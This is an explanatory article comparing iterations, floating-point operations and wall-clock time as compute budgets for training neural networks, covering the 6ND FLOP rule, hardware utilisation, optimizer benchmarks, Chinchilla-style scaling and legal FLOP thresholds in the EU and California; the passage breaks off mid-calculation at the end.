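# Iterations, FLOPs or wall-clock time as the compute budget for deep learning

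## What iterations, FLOPs and wall-clock time measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the function do a task well. This search takes a lot of computation, and a compute budget caps the amount. Researchers compare two ways of training a network by giving both the same budget and measuring the results. They can set the budget in iterations, the number of times the parameters change; in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the number of additions and multiplications that training requires; or in wall-clock time, how long the run takes. Two runs with equal budgets in one unit often have unequal budgets in the others, so the choice of unit affects the comparison.

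### What happens in one iteration

Training is a loop, and *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) describes a typical iteration. The program reads a batch, which is a small portion of the training data, and the computer's main processor prepares it, for instance by decompressing images. The batch then moves to an accelerator, a chip that does many multiplications at once, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU).

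An iteration, which papers also call a step, is one update of the network's parameters. First, the forward pass runs the batch through the network layer by layer. Comparing the outputs with the right answers gives a single number, the loss, which is high when the outputs are poor. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule and intermediate results kept from the forward pass (activations) to compute the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Finally, an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into changes, moves every parameter a little in a direction that should lower the loss.

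Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a training text of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. The usual batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, roughly half a million tokens in total. Researchers can choose a different batch size, and an iteration with a batch twice as large needs about twice the arithmetic but still counts as one iteration.

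The size of each parameter change depends on the learning rate, which most runs vary according to a learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate linearly over the first 3,000 iterations and then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. This kind of schedule depends on when the run will end. Halfway down the cosine, the learning rate is still half its peak, so a run stopped there differs from one planned to end there, whose learning rate would have reached zero. Anyone who sets a budget in hours therefore has to work out before starting how many iterations will fit.

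### Fixed budgets and targets

The claim that one method trains faster than another means little until someone defines when training ends. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) compares two runs of the same optimizer on the same image classifier. The runs finished with validation errors (errors on images held out from training) of 24.0% and 24.4%, but their error curves crossed several times along the way. The curves still crossed when the researchers left out the early part of training and plotted only the best error so far. The run that finished with the higher error was ahead for much of the plot, so a shorter budget could easily have reversed the ranking.

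One can get a number out of such curves by fixing the budget and comparing the quality each run reaches, or by fixing the quality and comparing the iterations, FLOPs or time each run needs to reach it. The second measure is called time-to-target when the budget is measured in time. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a benchmarking platform for numerical optimization, describe the fixed budget as a vertical cut through the curves and the fixed target as a horizontal one. They prefer the horizontal cut because only it supports a statement like "A is twice as fast as B". If A reaches half of B's loss on the same budget, that alone doesn't show how much better A is, since the last stretch of improvement may be easy or extremely hard.

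This seems right, but a run may never reach the target, and then it has no time-to-target. AlgoPerf, the benchmark that Dahl's group built, uses a target and adds a cap on running time. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports AlgoPerf's latest results and finds that loosening the targets by 12% moves an optimizer called Muon from sixth place to first. Muon had come close to the original targets on many tasks but received no credit for them. Dahl and colleagues concede that any target is somewhat arbitrary, and take this as a reason to standardize targets before the comparison starts. A comparison at a fixed budget always produces a result, but the result holds only for that budget.

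Whatever the unit, a benchmark can either fix a compute budget and measure the quality reached, or fix a quality target and measure the compute used. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, AI agents rewrite a small language model's training program to get the lowest loss within a fixed training time. In NanoGPT-Bench, the goal is to reach a required quality in the shortest time. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapts Karpathy's testbed into separate contests that share one quality threshold. Agents minimize the number of updates needed to reach it in one contest and the elapsed time in another.

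### Why training costs about 6ND FLOPs

FLOPs are a count of operations, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a device performs them each second. Writers often confuse the two. For example, *transformer math*, a guide from the open research group EleutherAI, gives the throughput of a set of GPUs, which is a rate, in "FLOPs", but later gives rates in "TFLOP/s". The petaFLOP/s-day, a unit common in papers on scaling, is also confusing because it sounds like a duration but is a count of 8.64×10^19 operations.

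The FLOPs used by a language model are simple to estimate. Nearly all the parameters of a Transformer, the standard architecture, are in matrices that multiply the activations. Suppose one such matrix has p rows and m columns, hence p × m parameters, and t tokens pass through it.

- In the forward pass, each token meets each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOPs per parameter and token, or 2tpm in all.
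- The backward pass needs the gradient for the matrix's own parameters, since the optimizer will use it. This is another matrix product of the same size: 2tpm.
- It also needs the gradient for the matrix's inputs, because the chain rule cannot continue into the preceding layer without it. Another 2tpm.

The total is 6 FLOPs per parameter and token, 2 forward and 4 backward. Adding up over all matrices, for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

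training FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this derivation in full. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) uses the same reasoning to calculate GPT-3's training compute. Kaplan and colleagues write the rule as 6NBS, where B is the batch size in tokens and S is the number of iterations. This equals 6ND because B × S = D, and it means that a single iteration takes 6NB FLOPs.

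The rule leaves out the optimizer's own arithmetic. This hardly matters for a common optimizer such as Adam, which performs perhaps one or two dozen operations per parameter at each update, while the forward and backward passes over a batch of 500,000 tokens perform three million per parameter. The omission can matter for an optimizer that multiplies large matrices at every update.

The rule also leaves out attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the others in its context. Attention's compute per token grows with the length of the context. How To Scale Your Model estimates the ratio of this compute to the rest as the context length divided by eight times the model's width. For a width of about 8,000, attention adds around 3% at 2,000 tokens of context and equals the rest of the compute only at about 64,000 tokens.

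Other designs change what goes into the formula. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, so N has to mean the parameters active for one token. In one example from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a layer stores 128 subnetworks and each token uses four. The satellite-image model in *TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026) passes three versions of each example through its encoder at every step, so its factor is 18. Researchers also disagree about smaller items, such as whether N includes the embedding parameters that turn tokens into vectors. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) discusses this difference.

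### From FLOPs to hours

Chip makers publish a peak rate for each device. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 312 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for Nvidia's A100 and 989.4 for its successor, the H100, in the 16-bit arithmetic usual in training. Real runs are well below the peak rate because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for other chips.

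Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) measures the shortfall. It is the FLOPs that the model's training requires per second of running time, divided by the hardware's peak FLOP/s. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOPs required per token, then dividing by the peak. For several devices, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) divides by their combined peak.

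MFU counts only the operations that training requires. Engineers short of memory often discard activations and compute them again during the backward pass. When Tao and colleagues did this throughout a model, peak memory fell by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth. MFU also fell, even though the chips performed more arithmetic per token, because it excludes the repeated operations.

These quantities fit together in one identity:

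time = iterations × FLOPs per iteration ÷ (devices × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

The numerator is the run's total FLOP count, and the denominator is the rate at which the machine performs those FLOPs. EleutherAI gives a shorter version, in which total compute equals throughput multiplied by time. The identity always holds because utilisation is calculated from measured time. It can serve as a forecast only if someone can estimate utilisation before the run, and whether anyone can do so reliably is an empirical question.

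Multiplying wall-clock time by the number of devices gives device-hours (GPU-hours, if the devices are GPUs). A thousand GPUs running for one hour and one GPU running for a thousand hours both use a thousand GPU-hours. On rented hardware they may well cost the same, although the single GPU takes nearly six weeks to finish.

### One run in every unit

Suppose a model has 1 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens in batches of 500,000 tokens. Training then takes 20 billion / 500,000 = 40,000 iterations. Each iteration uses 6 × 10^9 × 500,000 = 3 × 10^15 FLOPs, so the whole run uses 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, or about 1.4 petaFLOP/s-days.

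Eight H100s have a combined peak of about 7.9×10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they deliver about 3.2×10^15 FLOP/s, so an iteration takes a little under a second and the run takes about 10.5 hours, or 84 device-hours. At 20% the same run takes 21 hours. Both percentages are realistic. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady-state figure of 21%.

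Each later row of the table changes one thing from the first row and keeps the rest, including the utilisation, the same. In practice, a larger batch or more devices would probably change the utilisation too.

| Run | Iterations | FLOPs | Hours | Device-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s at 40% utilisation | 40,000 | 1.2×10^20 | 10.5 | 84 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 40,000 | 1.2×10^20 | 21 | 168 |
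| Batches of 1 million tokens | 20,000 | 1.2×10^20 | 10.5 | 84 |
| Sixteen H100s | 40,000 | 1.2×10^20 | 5.3 | 84 |
| Eight A100s | 40,000 | 1.2×10^20 | 33 | 267 |

Wani and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a far larger run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. They get 1.7×10^24 FLOPs and, at 38% utilisation, about 1.26 million H100-hours, or 18 years on eight H100s.

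Each dispute about compute budgets concerns one term of the identity, such as the number of iterations. An optimizer may reach a target in fewer iterations but take more time, because each iteration takes longer. When Kasimbeg and colleagues rescored their entries by iterations, one version of Muon did slightly better than it had by time, though a better-optimized version of the same method could also do well by time. People who count iterations and people who measure time disagree about whether slow code should count against the method.

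FLOPs per iteration depend on batch size. The third row of the table halves the number of iterations but uses the same total FLOPs, and there is no guarantee that 20,000 updates on large batches improve the model as much as 40,000 on small ones. The scaling law in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) therefore has separate terms for the number of iterations and the batch size, where earlier laws had only their product, D. FLOPs per iteration also depend on which operations are counted, which is disputed.

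The time saved by paying for more devices depends on how efficiently they work together. The fourth row assumes that sixteen chips work as efficiently as eight, which is harder to achieve as each chip's share of the batch shrinks. Differences in peak FLOP/s make times hard to compare across laboratories. The A100 run in the last row takes three times as long as the H100 run, even though the training method is identical.

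How well FLOP counts predict wall-clock time depends on utilisation. If utilisation were the same for every method on a given machine, FLOPs and hours would rank all methods the same way, and the choice between them would be a matter of convenience. But a method that halves both the FLOPs and the utilisation of another takes just as long to run.

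## The case for counting iterations

Counting iterations requires neither timing the run nor agreeing on which operations to include. A run of 40,000 updates has the same iteration count on any machine, even if someone repeats it years later on newer hardware. Measured speed is much less stable because, as Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) note in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, it depends on the hardware, the software framework and even the programmer's skill.

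Counting iterations also lets people who study optimizers measure how much a model learns from each update. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and Vyas (2025) counted iterations to find out how much better optimizers could get. The Gauss-Newton method estimates the curvature of the loss to decide how far to move in each direction, and practical optimizers approximate calculations of this kind to save compute. To measure how much progress per iteration is lost by approximating, Abreu et al. applied the full method to language models of up to 150 million parameters. It needed 5.4 times fewer iterations than Muon and SOAP, two strong optimizers that treat each layer's gradient as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. A comparison by time would mostly have measured how long the full calculation takes. The result suggests that better approximations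 are worth looking for, although the full method is not itself a faster way to train.

Counting iterations also keeps good methods from being rejected because their code is still slow. Dehghani and colleagues worry that methods which seem fast attract more users, who optimize them further, so the field may settle on whichever methods were engineered for speed first. The NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model efficiently, now has a track that removes this pressure. Earlier tracks were timed, but in this one the winner reaches a target loss in the fewest steps, however long each step takes. Entrants may change the optimizer and related settings but not the model or the data. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how AI coding agents made about 10,000 attempts on idle machines and got the record down to 2,930 steps, only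 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990. The count is exact, but the loss after a given number of steps varies with the random seed, so the rules require entries to pass a statistical test.

Finally, most learning-rate schedules are written in iterations. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) describes how a comparison can mislead when the schedule and the measurement use different units. Suppose a baseline and a new method train for the same number of iterations and end up equally good, but the new method finishes sooner. Comparing the two models when the new method finishes would show a speedup, but the baseline's learning rate is still high at that point, and with a shorter schedule the baseline might have done just as well in the same time. Kaddour's group set budgets in hours, so they made the learning rate follow elapsed time. A budget in iterations avoids the problem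 as long as the results are also reported in iterations. Even Dahl and colleagues, who score AlgoPerf by time, converted hours into steps when they set its targets, because the four optimizers they used took almost equally long per step.

### What optimizer studies count

Two large studies from September 2025 compare optimizers for language models. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) sets budgets in iterations and also states them in tokens, so that runs with different batch sizes can be compared. The study trained about 2,900 models, the largest with 720 million parameters. Its baseline is AdamW, the variant of Adam that has long been the standard choice for language models. At the largest size, with batches of a million tokens, AdEMAMix and MARS led by a wide margin. AdEMAMix adds a slower-moving average of past gradients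 to AdamW, and MARS is designed to reduce the noise in the gradients.

In a separate test, Semenov and colleagues timed each optimizer for 100 iterations on a single GPU, with batches of 16 sequences and models of 30 million to 1 billion parameters. Nearly all took about the same time, but SOAP was slower, increasingly so as the models grew. This seems to justify ranking most of the methods by iterations, but not SOAP. At 720 million parameters SOAP beat AdamW only in the shorter runs, and slower iterations would reduce that lead. However, the small batches in the timing test put optimizers that need more computation per update at a disadvantage. An optimizer does the same work per update whatever the batch size, so on the same hardware it takes up a larger share of an iteration with 16 sequences than with the 1,984 used in the 720-million-parameter runs.

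Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, count tokens. For each model size, they fit a curve that predicts AdamW's final loss from the number of training tokens. They then take the loss that another optimizer reached and read off the number of tokens AdamW would have needed to reach it:

speedup = tokens AdamW would need ÷ tokens the other optimizer used

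Earlier papers often claimed speedups of 2×. Wen and colleagues tuned every method carefully, including AdamW, and found no speedup above 1.4×. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best methods' speedup was only about 1.1×.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* gives no timings in its main text. It justifies counting tokens by citing earlier work in which well-implemented matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, added less than 10% to the time per step. This overhead matters little for a 1.4× speedup, since at least 1.27× would remain. But at a fixed batch size, 10% more time per step would cancel a 1.1× speedup. The overhead therefore matters most for the largest models in the study, where the gains are smallest.

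Muon did better than MARS in Wen's experiments but worse in Semenov's. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. They used at least 400,000 tokens per batch, while the most thoroughly tuned runs in the other study used about 100,000 or fewer, and smaller batches favour methods that average out noise. They attribute the difference in batch size to hardware, because they needed large batches to keep their 128 chips busy, while Semenov's group seems to have used at most eight GPUs. Wen's group also tuned learning rates more extensively, so batch size may not be the whole explanation. If they are right about it, hardware can affect a comparison even when nobody measures time, because it affects which batch sizes researchers choose.

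More recent papers often report the iteration count and the time per iteration together. *TUON* (2026) compares optimizers over a fixed number of iterations, then gives each one's average time per iteration on identical hardware. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the new optimizer's iterations took at most 12.5% longer than AdamW's. The stated aim was to rule out a serious overhead, not to claim a speed advantage. *AMUSE* (2026) also gives the time needed to reach fixed targets, calculated from each optimizer's average speed. According to Dahl and colleagues, the 2019 benchmark DeepOBS already recommended reporting the error after a fixed number of steps together with the time per step.

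### When fewer iterations take longer

Suppose AdamW reaches a target in 10,000 iterations of one second each. A new optimizer needs 30% fewer iterations, but each takes 50% longer. The new run lasts

7,000 × 1.5 seconds = 10,500 seconds

which is 5% longer than AdamW's 10,000 seconds. In general, a method that needs a fraction f of the baseline's iterations saves time only if each one takes less than 1/f times as long. For f = 0.7, the limit is about 1.43.

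People who count iterations can answer that the code may improve. If engineers cut the extra time per iteration from 50% to 10%, the same optimizer finishes in 7,700 seconds, and discarding it after the first timing would have been a mistake. This is a fair reply, but it depends on a prediction about future engineering, and some overheads are hard to remove. The saving in iterations may also be much smaller than 30%. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a matrix-based method that saves 20% of the tokens and adds 5% to the time per step, so a run at a fixed batch size takes 16% less time. If the method saved only 4% of the tokens with the same overhead, the run would take slightly longer than without it.

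An optimizer can realistically add 50% to the time per iteration. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares optimizers on models that learn to generate data by removing noise. On one Transformer, Muon's steps took 8% longer than AdamW's, and SOAP's took 52% longer. On a convolutional image model, Muon's took 104% longer and SOAP's 190% longer. Muon would need less than half as many iterations as AdamW to match its training time on that model. An optimizer's overhead therefore depends on the model, so researchers can't apply a single figure everywhere.

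It is less clear that the problem gets worse with scale. *RMNP* (2026) reports that the step specific to Muon takes 1.48 seconds per 100 iterations for a model with 60 million parameters and 36.65 seconds for one with 1.5 billion, and presents this as a growing bottleneck. But the parameter count and the step's time both grew about 25-fold, and the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes grows in roughly the same proportion, so these figures alone don't show that the step takes a larger share of each iteration's time. The experiments also used batches of only 16, and larger batches would make that share smaller.

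### What counts as one iteration

The designer of a method has some freedom to decide what counts as an update. Dehghani and colleagues object to step counts for this reason, citing lookahead optimizers as an example. These make several ordinary updates on a working copy of the parameters, then move the main copy part of the way towards the result. Counting only the main copy's moves can make the iteration count several times smaller without saving any computation.

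The same ambiguity comes up in distributed training. In DiLoCo, each machine makes many inner updates on its own before the machines combine their results in one outer update. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) plots loss against the number of steps for AdamW and for DiLoCo with 32 inner steps. This comparison is fair only if a step means an inner update. If it meant an outer update, DiLoCo would appear to take 1/32 as many steps as it does.

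Doing more work in each iteration can still make training faster. In reinforcement learning, a language model typically generates a batch of answers, receives scores for them and then updates its parameters. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) introduces a method that tries to move the model as far with one batch as several updates would. Counting each batch as a step, the method reaches the best score of GRPO, a standard algorithm, in 3.2 to 4.9 times fewer steps. This count overstates the speedup, since measured time falls by a factor of only 2.1 to 3.4. Some steps run three backward passes, so each step takes about 1.5 times as long as one of GRPO's. The increase is no larger because generating the answers takes most of the time and happens only once per step.

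The amount of computation in an iteration depends on batch size, even when the training method stays the same. Semenov and colleagues trained models on the same 2.1 billion tokens in 128,000 iterations with small batches and in 16,000 with batches eight times as large. Measured in iterations, training with the larger batches appears to use one-eighth as much compute.

Researchers can ban these manoeuvres in their own experiments by fixing the batch size and defining an update in advance, but an open competition can't do this without also banning some good ideas. Dahl and colleagues rejected step counts for AlgoPerf because entrants are free to redefine a step, though they accept that counting steps is convenient when every iteration of a run takes the same time and the time per step is easy to measure. Kasimbeg's group later rescored AlgoPerf by iterations as a supplement to the official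 times.

### Tokens, gradients and time per iteration

Xu lists five budgets for comparing optimizers: tokens, gradient evaluations, FLOPs, time and memory. A gradient evaluation is one calculation of the gradient on one batch. Iterations are not on the list, but tokens and gradient evaluations have much of the same advantage, since neither depends on the speed of the machine.

The table shows how these substitutes deal with the objections. The first row is the earlier example of 20 billion tokens in batches of 500,000 on eight H100s. Each later row changes one thing and assumes the same utilisation for the forward and backward passes.

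| Run | Iterations | Tokens | Gradient evaluations | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 40,000 | 20 billion | 40,000 | 10.5 |
| Batches twice as large | 20,000 | 20 billion | 20,000 | 10.5 |
| Four updates counted as one | 10,000 | 20 billion | 40,000 | 10.5 |
| Two gradients for each update, on the same batch | 40,000 | 20 billion | 80,000 | 21 |
| Slow optimizer that adds 50% to each iteration | 40,000 | 20 billion | 40,000 | 15.8 |

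Counting tokens avoids the problems with batch size and packed updates. The second and third runs take as long as the first and appear to use less compute only when measured in iterations. Wen and colleagues tuned the batch size along with the other settings, so they had good reason to count tokens. But some optimizers compute a second gradient on the same batch, at a nearby point, before each update, and a token count leaves out this extra computation.

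Counting gradient evaluations captures that extra work, but it is less useful when batch sizes differ, because a gradient on a million tokens counts the same as one on 500,000. Dahl and colleagues point out that entrants may compute different derivatives, or none at all, so this count is no safer than counting steps in an open contest.

Forward passes matter for methods that choose their training data. Selective backprop, one of the methods that Kaddour and colleagues tested, runs the forward pass on a large pool of examples and favours those with a high loss when choosing which to use in the backward pass. A count of gradient evaluations leaves out the rejected examples. A count of tokens includes them only if the researchers define it that way, whereas a count of forward passes on every example always does.

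The slow optimizer in the last row doesn't show up in any of these counts, so it helps to report the time per iteration as well. A short timing test is enough if iterations take the same time throughout the run. It can mislead for a method such as layer stacking, which starts with a shallow network and repeatedly doubles its depth by copying layers, so that later iterations take longer than early ones. For such a method, the time per iteration has to be an average over the whole run. Multiplying that average by the number of iterations gives a wall-clock time, which depends on the hardware and the quality of the code like any other.

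## The case for counting floating-point operations

A FLOP count includes the work done inside each iteration, and researchers can calculate it without timing anything. For a language model, the 6ND rule needs only the number of parameters and training tokens, so researchers can apply it before they have chosen a cluster or written fast code. This is especially useful for the largest models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that developers can typically train such a model only once, so they have to compare designs that they will mostly never train.

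FLOPs also account for the size of the model and the batch, so at a fixed FLOP budget a run with larger batches gets fewer updates. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared batch sizes at a budget of 10^20 FLOPs. Batches of 2 million tokens gave a higher loss than batches of 1 million, which they attributed to the smaller number of updates. At equal iterations, the run with larger batches would have trained on twice as much data and would probably have reached a lower loss.

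### Green AI

In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) made an early case for FLOPs as a standard measure. They worried that AI research rewarded accuracy regardless of efficiency. In their sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, 75% to 90% of the papers from each conference mainly aimed to improve accuracy. They wanted papers to report efficiency too, partly so that a student with a laptop could still do publishable work.

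Schwartz and colleagues wanted a measure that was stable across laboratories, years and hardware. Carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply. Electricity use and elapsed time depend on the machine, and time also depends on whatever else is running on it. Parameter counts avoid these problems, but models with the same number of parameters can do very different amounts of work. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has more parameters than the later ResNet but needs far fewer FLOPs per image. Schwartz and colleagues chose to count operations, assigning an amount of work to one addition and to one multiplication and calculating the work for everything else from those two.

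Counting floating-point operations makes it possible to compare models over many years. *Green AI* reproduces a chart in which the compute used for leading models grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. A chart of training time in hours would have left out most of that growth, because chips got faster and laboratories used more of them at once.

Schwartz's group also argued that FLOPs are tied to energy use and correlate strongly with running time. Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021) replied in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* that FLOPs correlate poorly with energy use on GPUs and other highly parallel chips. Schwartz and colleagues concede that FLOP counts leave out memory, and that two implementations of the same model can perform very different amounts of work. FLOPs are easier to defend as a measure of the arithmetic a method requires than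 as a proxy for energy or time.

### Choosing a model's size at equal FLOPs

Hoffmann and colleagues used FLOP budgets to work out how large a language model should be. A larger model usually reaches a lower loss on the same data, so a comparison at equal iterations and batch size would nearly always favour the largest model. Under a fixed FLOP budget, a model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as many tokens, because training takes about 6ND FLOPs for N parameters and D tokens.

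The group fixed nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOPs. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, gave each one just enough tokens to use up the budget, and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run. When they plotted final loss against model size, the points for each budget formed a valley. Models to the left of the lowest point had too few parameters, and models to the right had seen too little data. They located each lowest point by fitting a parabola, then fitted a power law through those points. The best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51, where C is the budget. A developer with 100 times the compute should therefore use roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

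Kaplan and colleagues had found exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for data, so the same increase in compute would mean 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data. Hoffmann's group blames part of the disagreement on learning-rate schedules. Kaplan's group had used one schedule length for all models and measured losses partway through training, so comparisons at equal FLOPs still put short runs at a disadvantage.

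Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the final losses of their runs, more than 400 in all:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. To test their conclusions, the group trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, using the same compute budget. The last three rows of the table show the formula applied to both models.

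| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| FLOPs by the 6ND rule | 5.0×10^23 | 5.9×10^23 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurt its performance slightly, but the extra data more than made up for that. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

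The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is imperfect because the models differed in compute and optimizer. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla used 17% more compute, although Hoffmann's more detailed count puts Gopher at 6.3×10^23 FLOPs, which would mean Gopher used more. Chinchilla was also trained with AdamW, which the group found improves results by itself, while Gopher was trained with Adam. A smaller test is more convincing. At 10^21 FLOPs, with the same batch size and learning rate, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.7 billion, the size that Kaplan's results recommend.

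The exact exponents are less certain than the method. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the parabola fits. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), DeepMind never released the raw results of the equal-FLOP runs, so later researchers had to recover 245 data points from the published figures.

Researchers still set budgets this way. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) repeats the procedure, again with nine budgets, for models that generate text by filling in masked words over several passes. It concludes that LLaDA, one such model with 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens, should have had 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. Both designs use about 1.1×10^23 FLOPs. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) uses much smaller budgets, from 3×10^15 to 10^19 FLOPs.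 Over that range the best model size grows from 2.5 million to 700 million parameters, yet always training on 20 tokens per parameter gives a loss within 1% of the best. The loss curves are evidently quite flat near their minimum, so a developer can miss the ideal size by some distance with little increase in loss.

Many developers now deliberately depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget. A small model trained on far more data takes more compute to train than a larger model of the same quality, but less to run afterwards. This is a reason to include later use in the budget, which is easy to do in FLOPs. Running a trained model takes only the forward pass, about 2N FLOPs per token, so Chinchilla needs a quarter of Gopher's compute for every token it reads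 or writes. A developer who expects a model to process T tokens over its lifetime can minimize 6ND + 2NT. Iterations can't measure training and use together, because a model in use makes no updates.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers who want extra rules for the most capable AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before release. Training time would be a poor criterion, since a company could halve it by using twice as many chips. A limit in device-hours would need revising with each generation of chips, and the number of iterations depends on the batch size. Parameter counts don't reflect the amount of training data. In examples from the European Commission's guidance, a model with 600 million parameters used 1.3×10^23 FLOPs, more than the 7.5×10^22 used by a model with 3.8 billion. The smaller model was trained on 36 trillion tokens and the larger on 3.3 trillion.

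Capability tests would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but developers can't run them until the model exists. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, adds that benchmarks saturate and go out of date quickly. It supports compute as an imperfect proxy for now, because data quantity is a worse guide than data quality and developers must track compute for other purposes anyway. It also asks for an alternative based on capabilities.

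The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs in total. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The developer can contest the presumption with evidence that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The FLOP count therefore determines which developers have to make that case, rather than how dangerous their models are.

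The EU amended the Act in May 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

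Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. This includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples that are later discarded. Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a parent model whose outputs the new model learned from. Schwartz and colleagues, by contrast, wanted researchers to report the compute for all their tuning experiments. The difference makes sense because Schwartz's group wanted to know how much compute a research result took, while the AI Act is concerned with what a finished model can do.

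The guidelines also treat training compute above 10^23 FLOPs as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model may take on a provider's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes.

Developers may estimate the total from the model's architecture, for instance with the 6ND rule, or from hardware records. For the hardware method, the European Commission (2025) multiplies the number of devices, the seconds of use, the peak FLOP/s and the utilisation. One of its examples is an image generator that trained for 200,000 hours on A100s. With a peak of 300 teraFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives 1.1×10^23 FLOPs. At 40% utilisation it would give 8.6×10^22, which is below the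 10^23 threshold. The hardware method therefore loses one of the main advantages of FLOPs, because it requires knowing how efficiently the machine ran. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate.

California set a threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations the same developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

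Fixed FLOP thresholds become outdated as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same capabilities with fewer FLOPs. A model just below the threshold today may be more capable than one just above it a few years ago. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but then the rules also cover older, weaker models that used a lot of compute.

### One multiply-add or two operations

Modern chips do a multiplication and the following addition in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add. Some people count this as one operation and others as two. Schwartz and colleagues avoided the term FLOPs because it has no unique definition.

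Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, on 10 trillion tokens. Counting a multiply-add as two operations gives

6 × (2×10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2×10^25 FLOPs

Counting it as one gives

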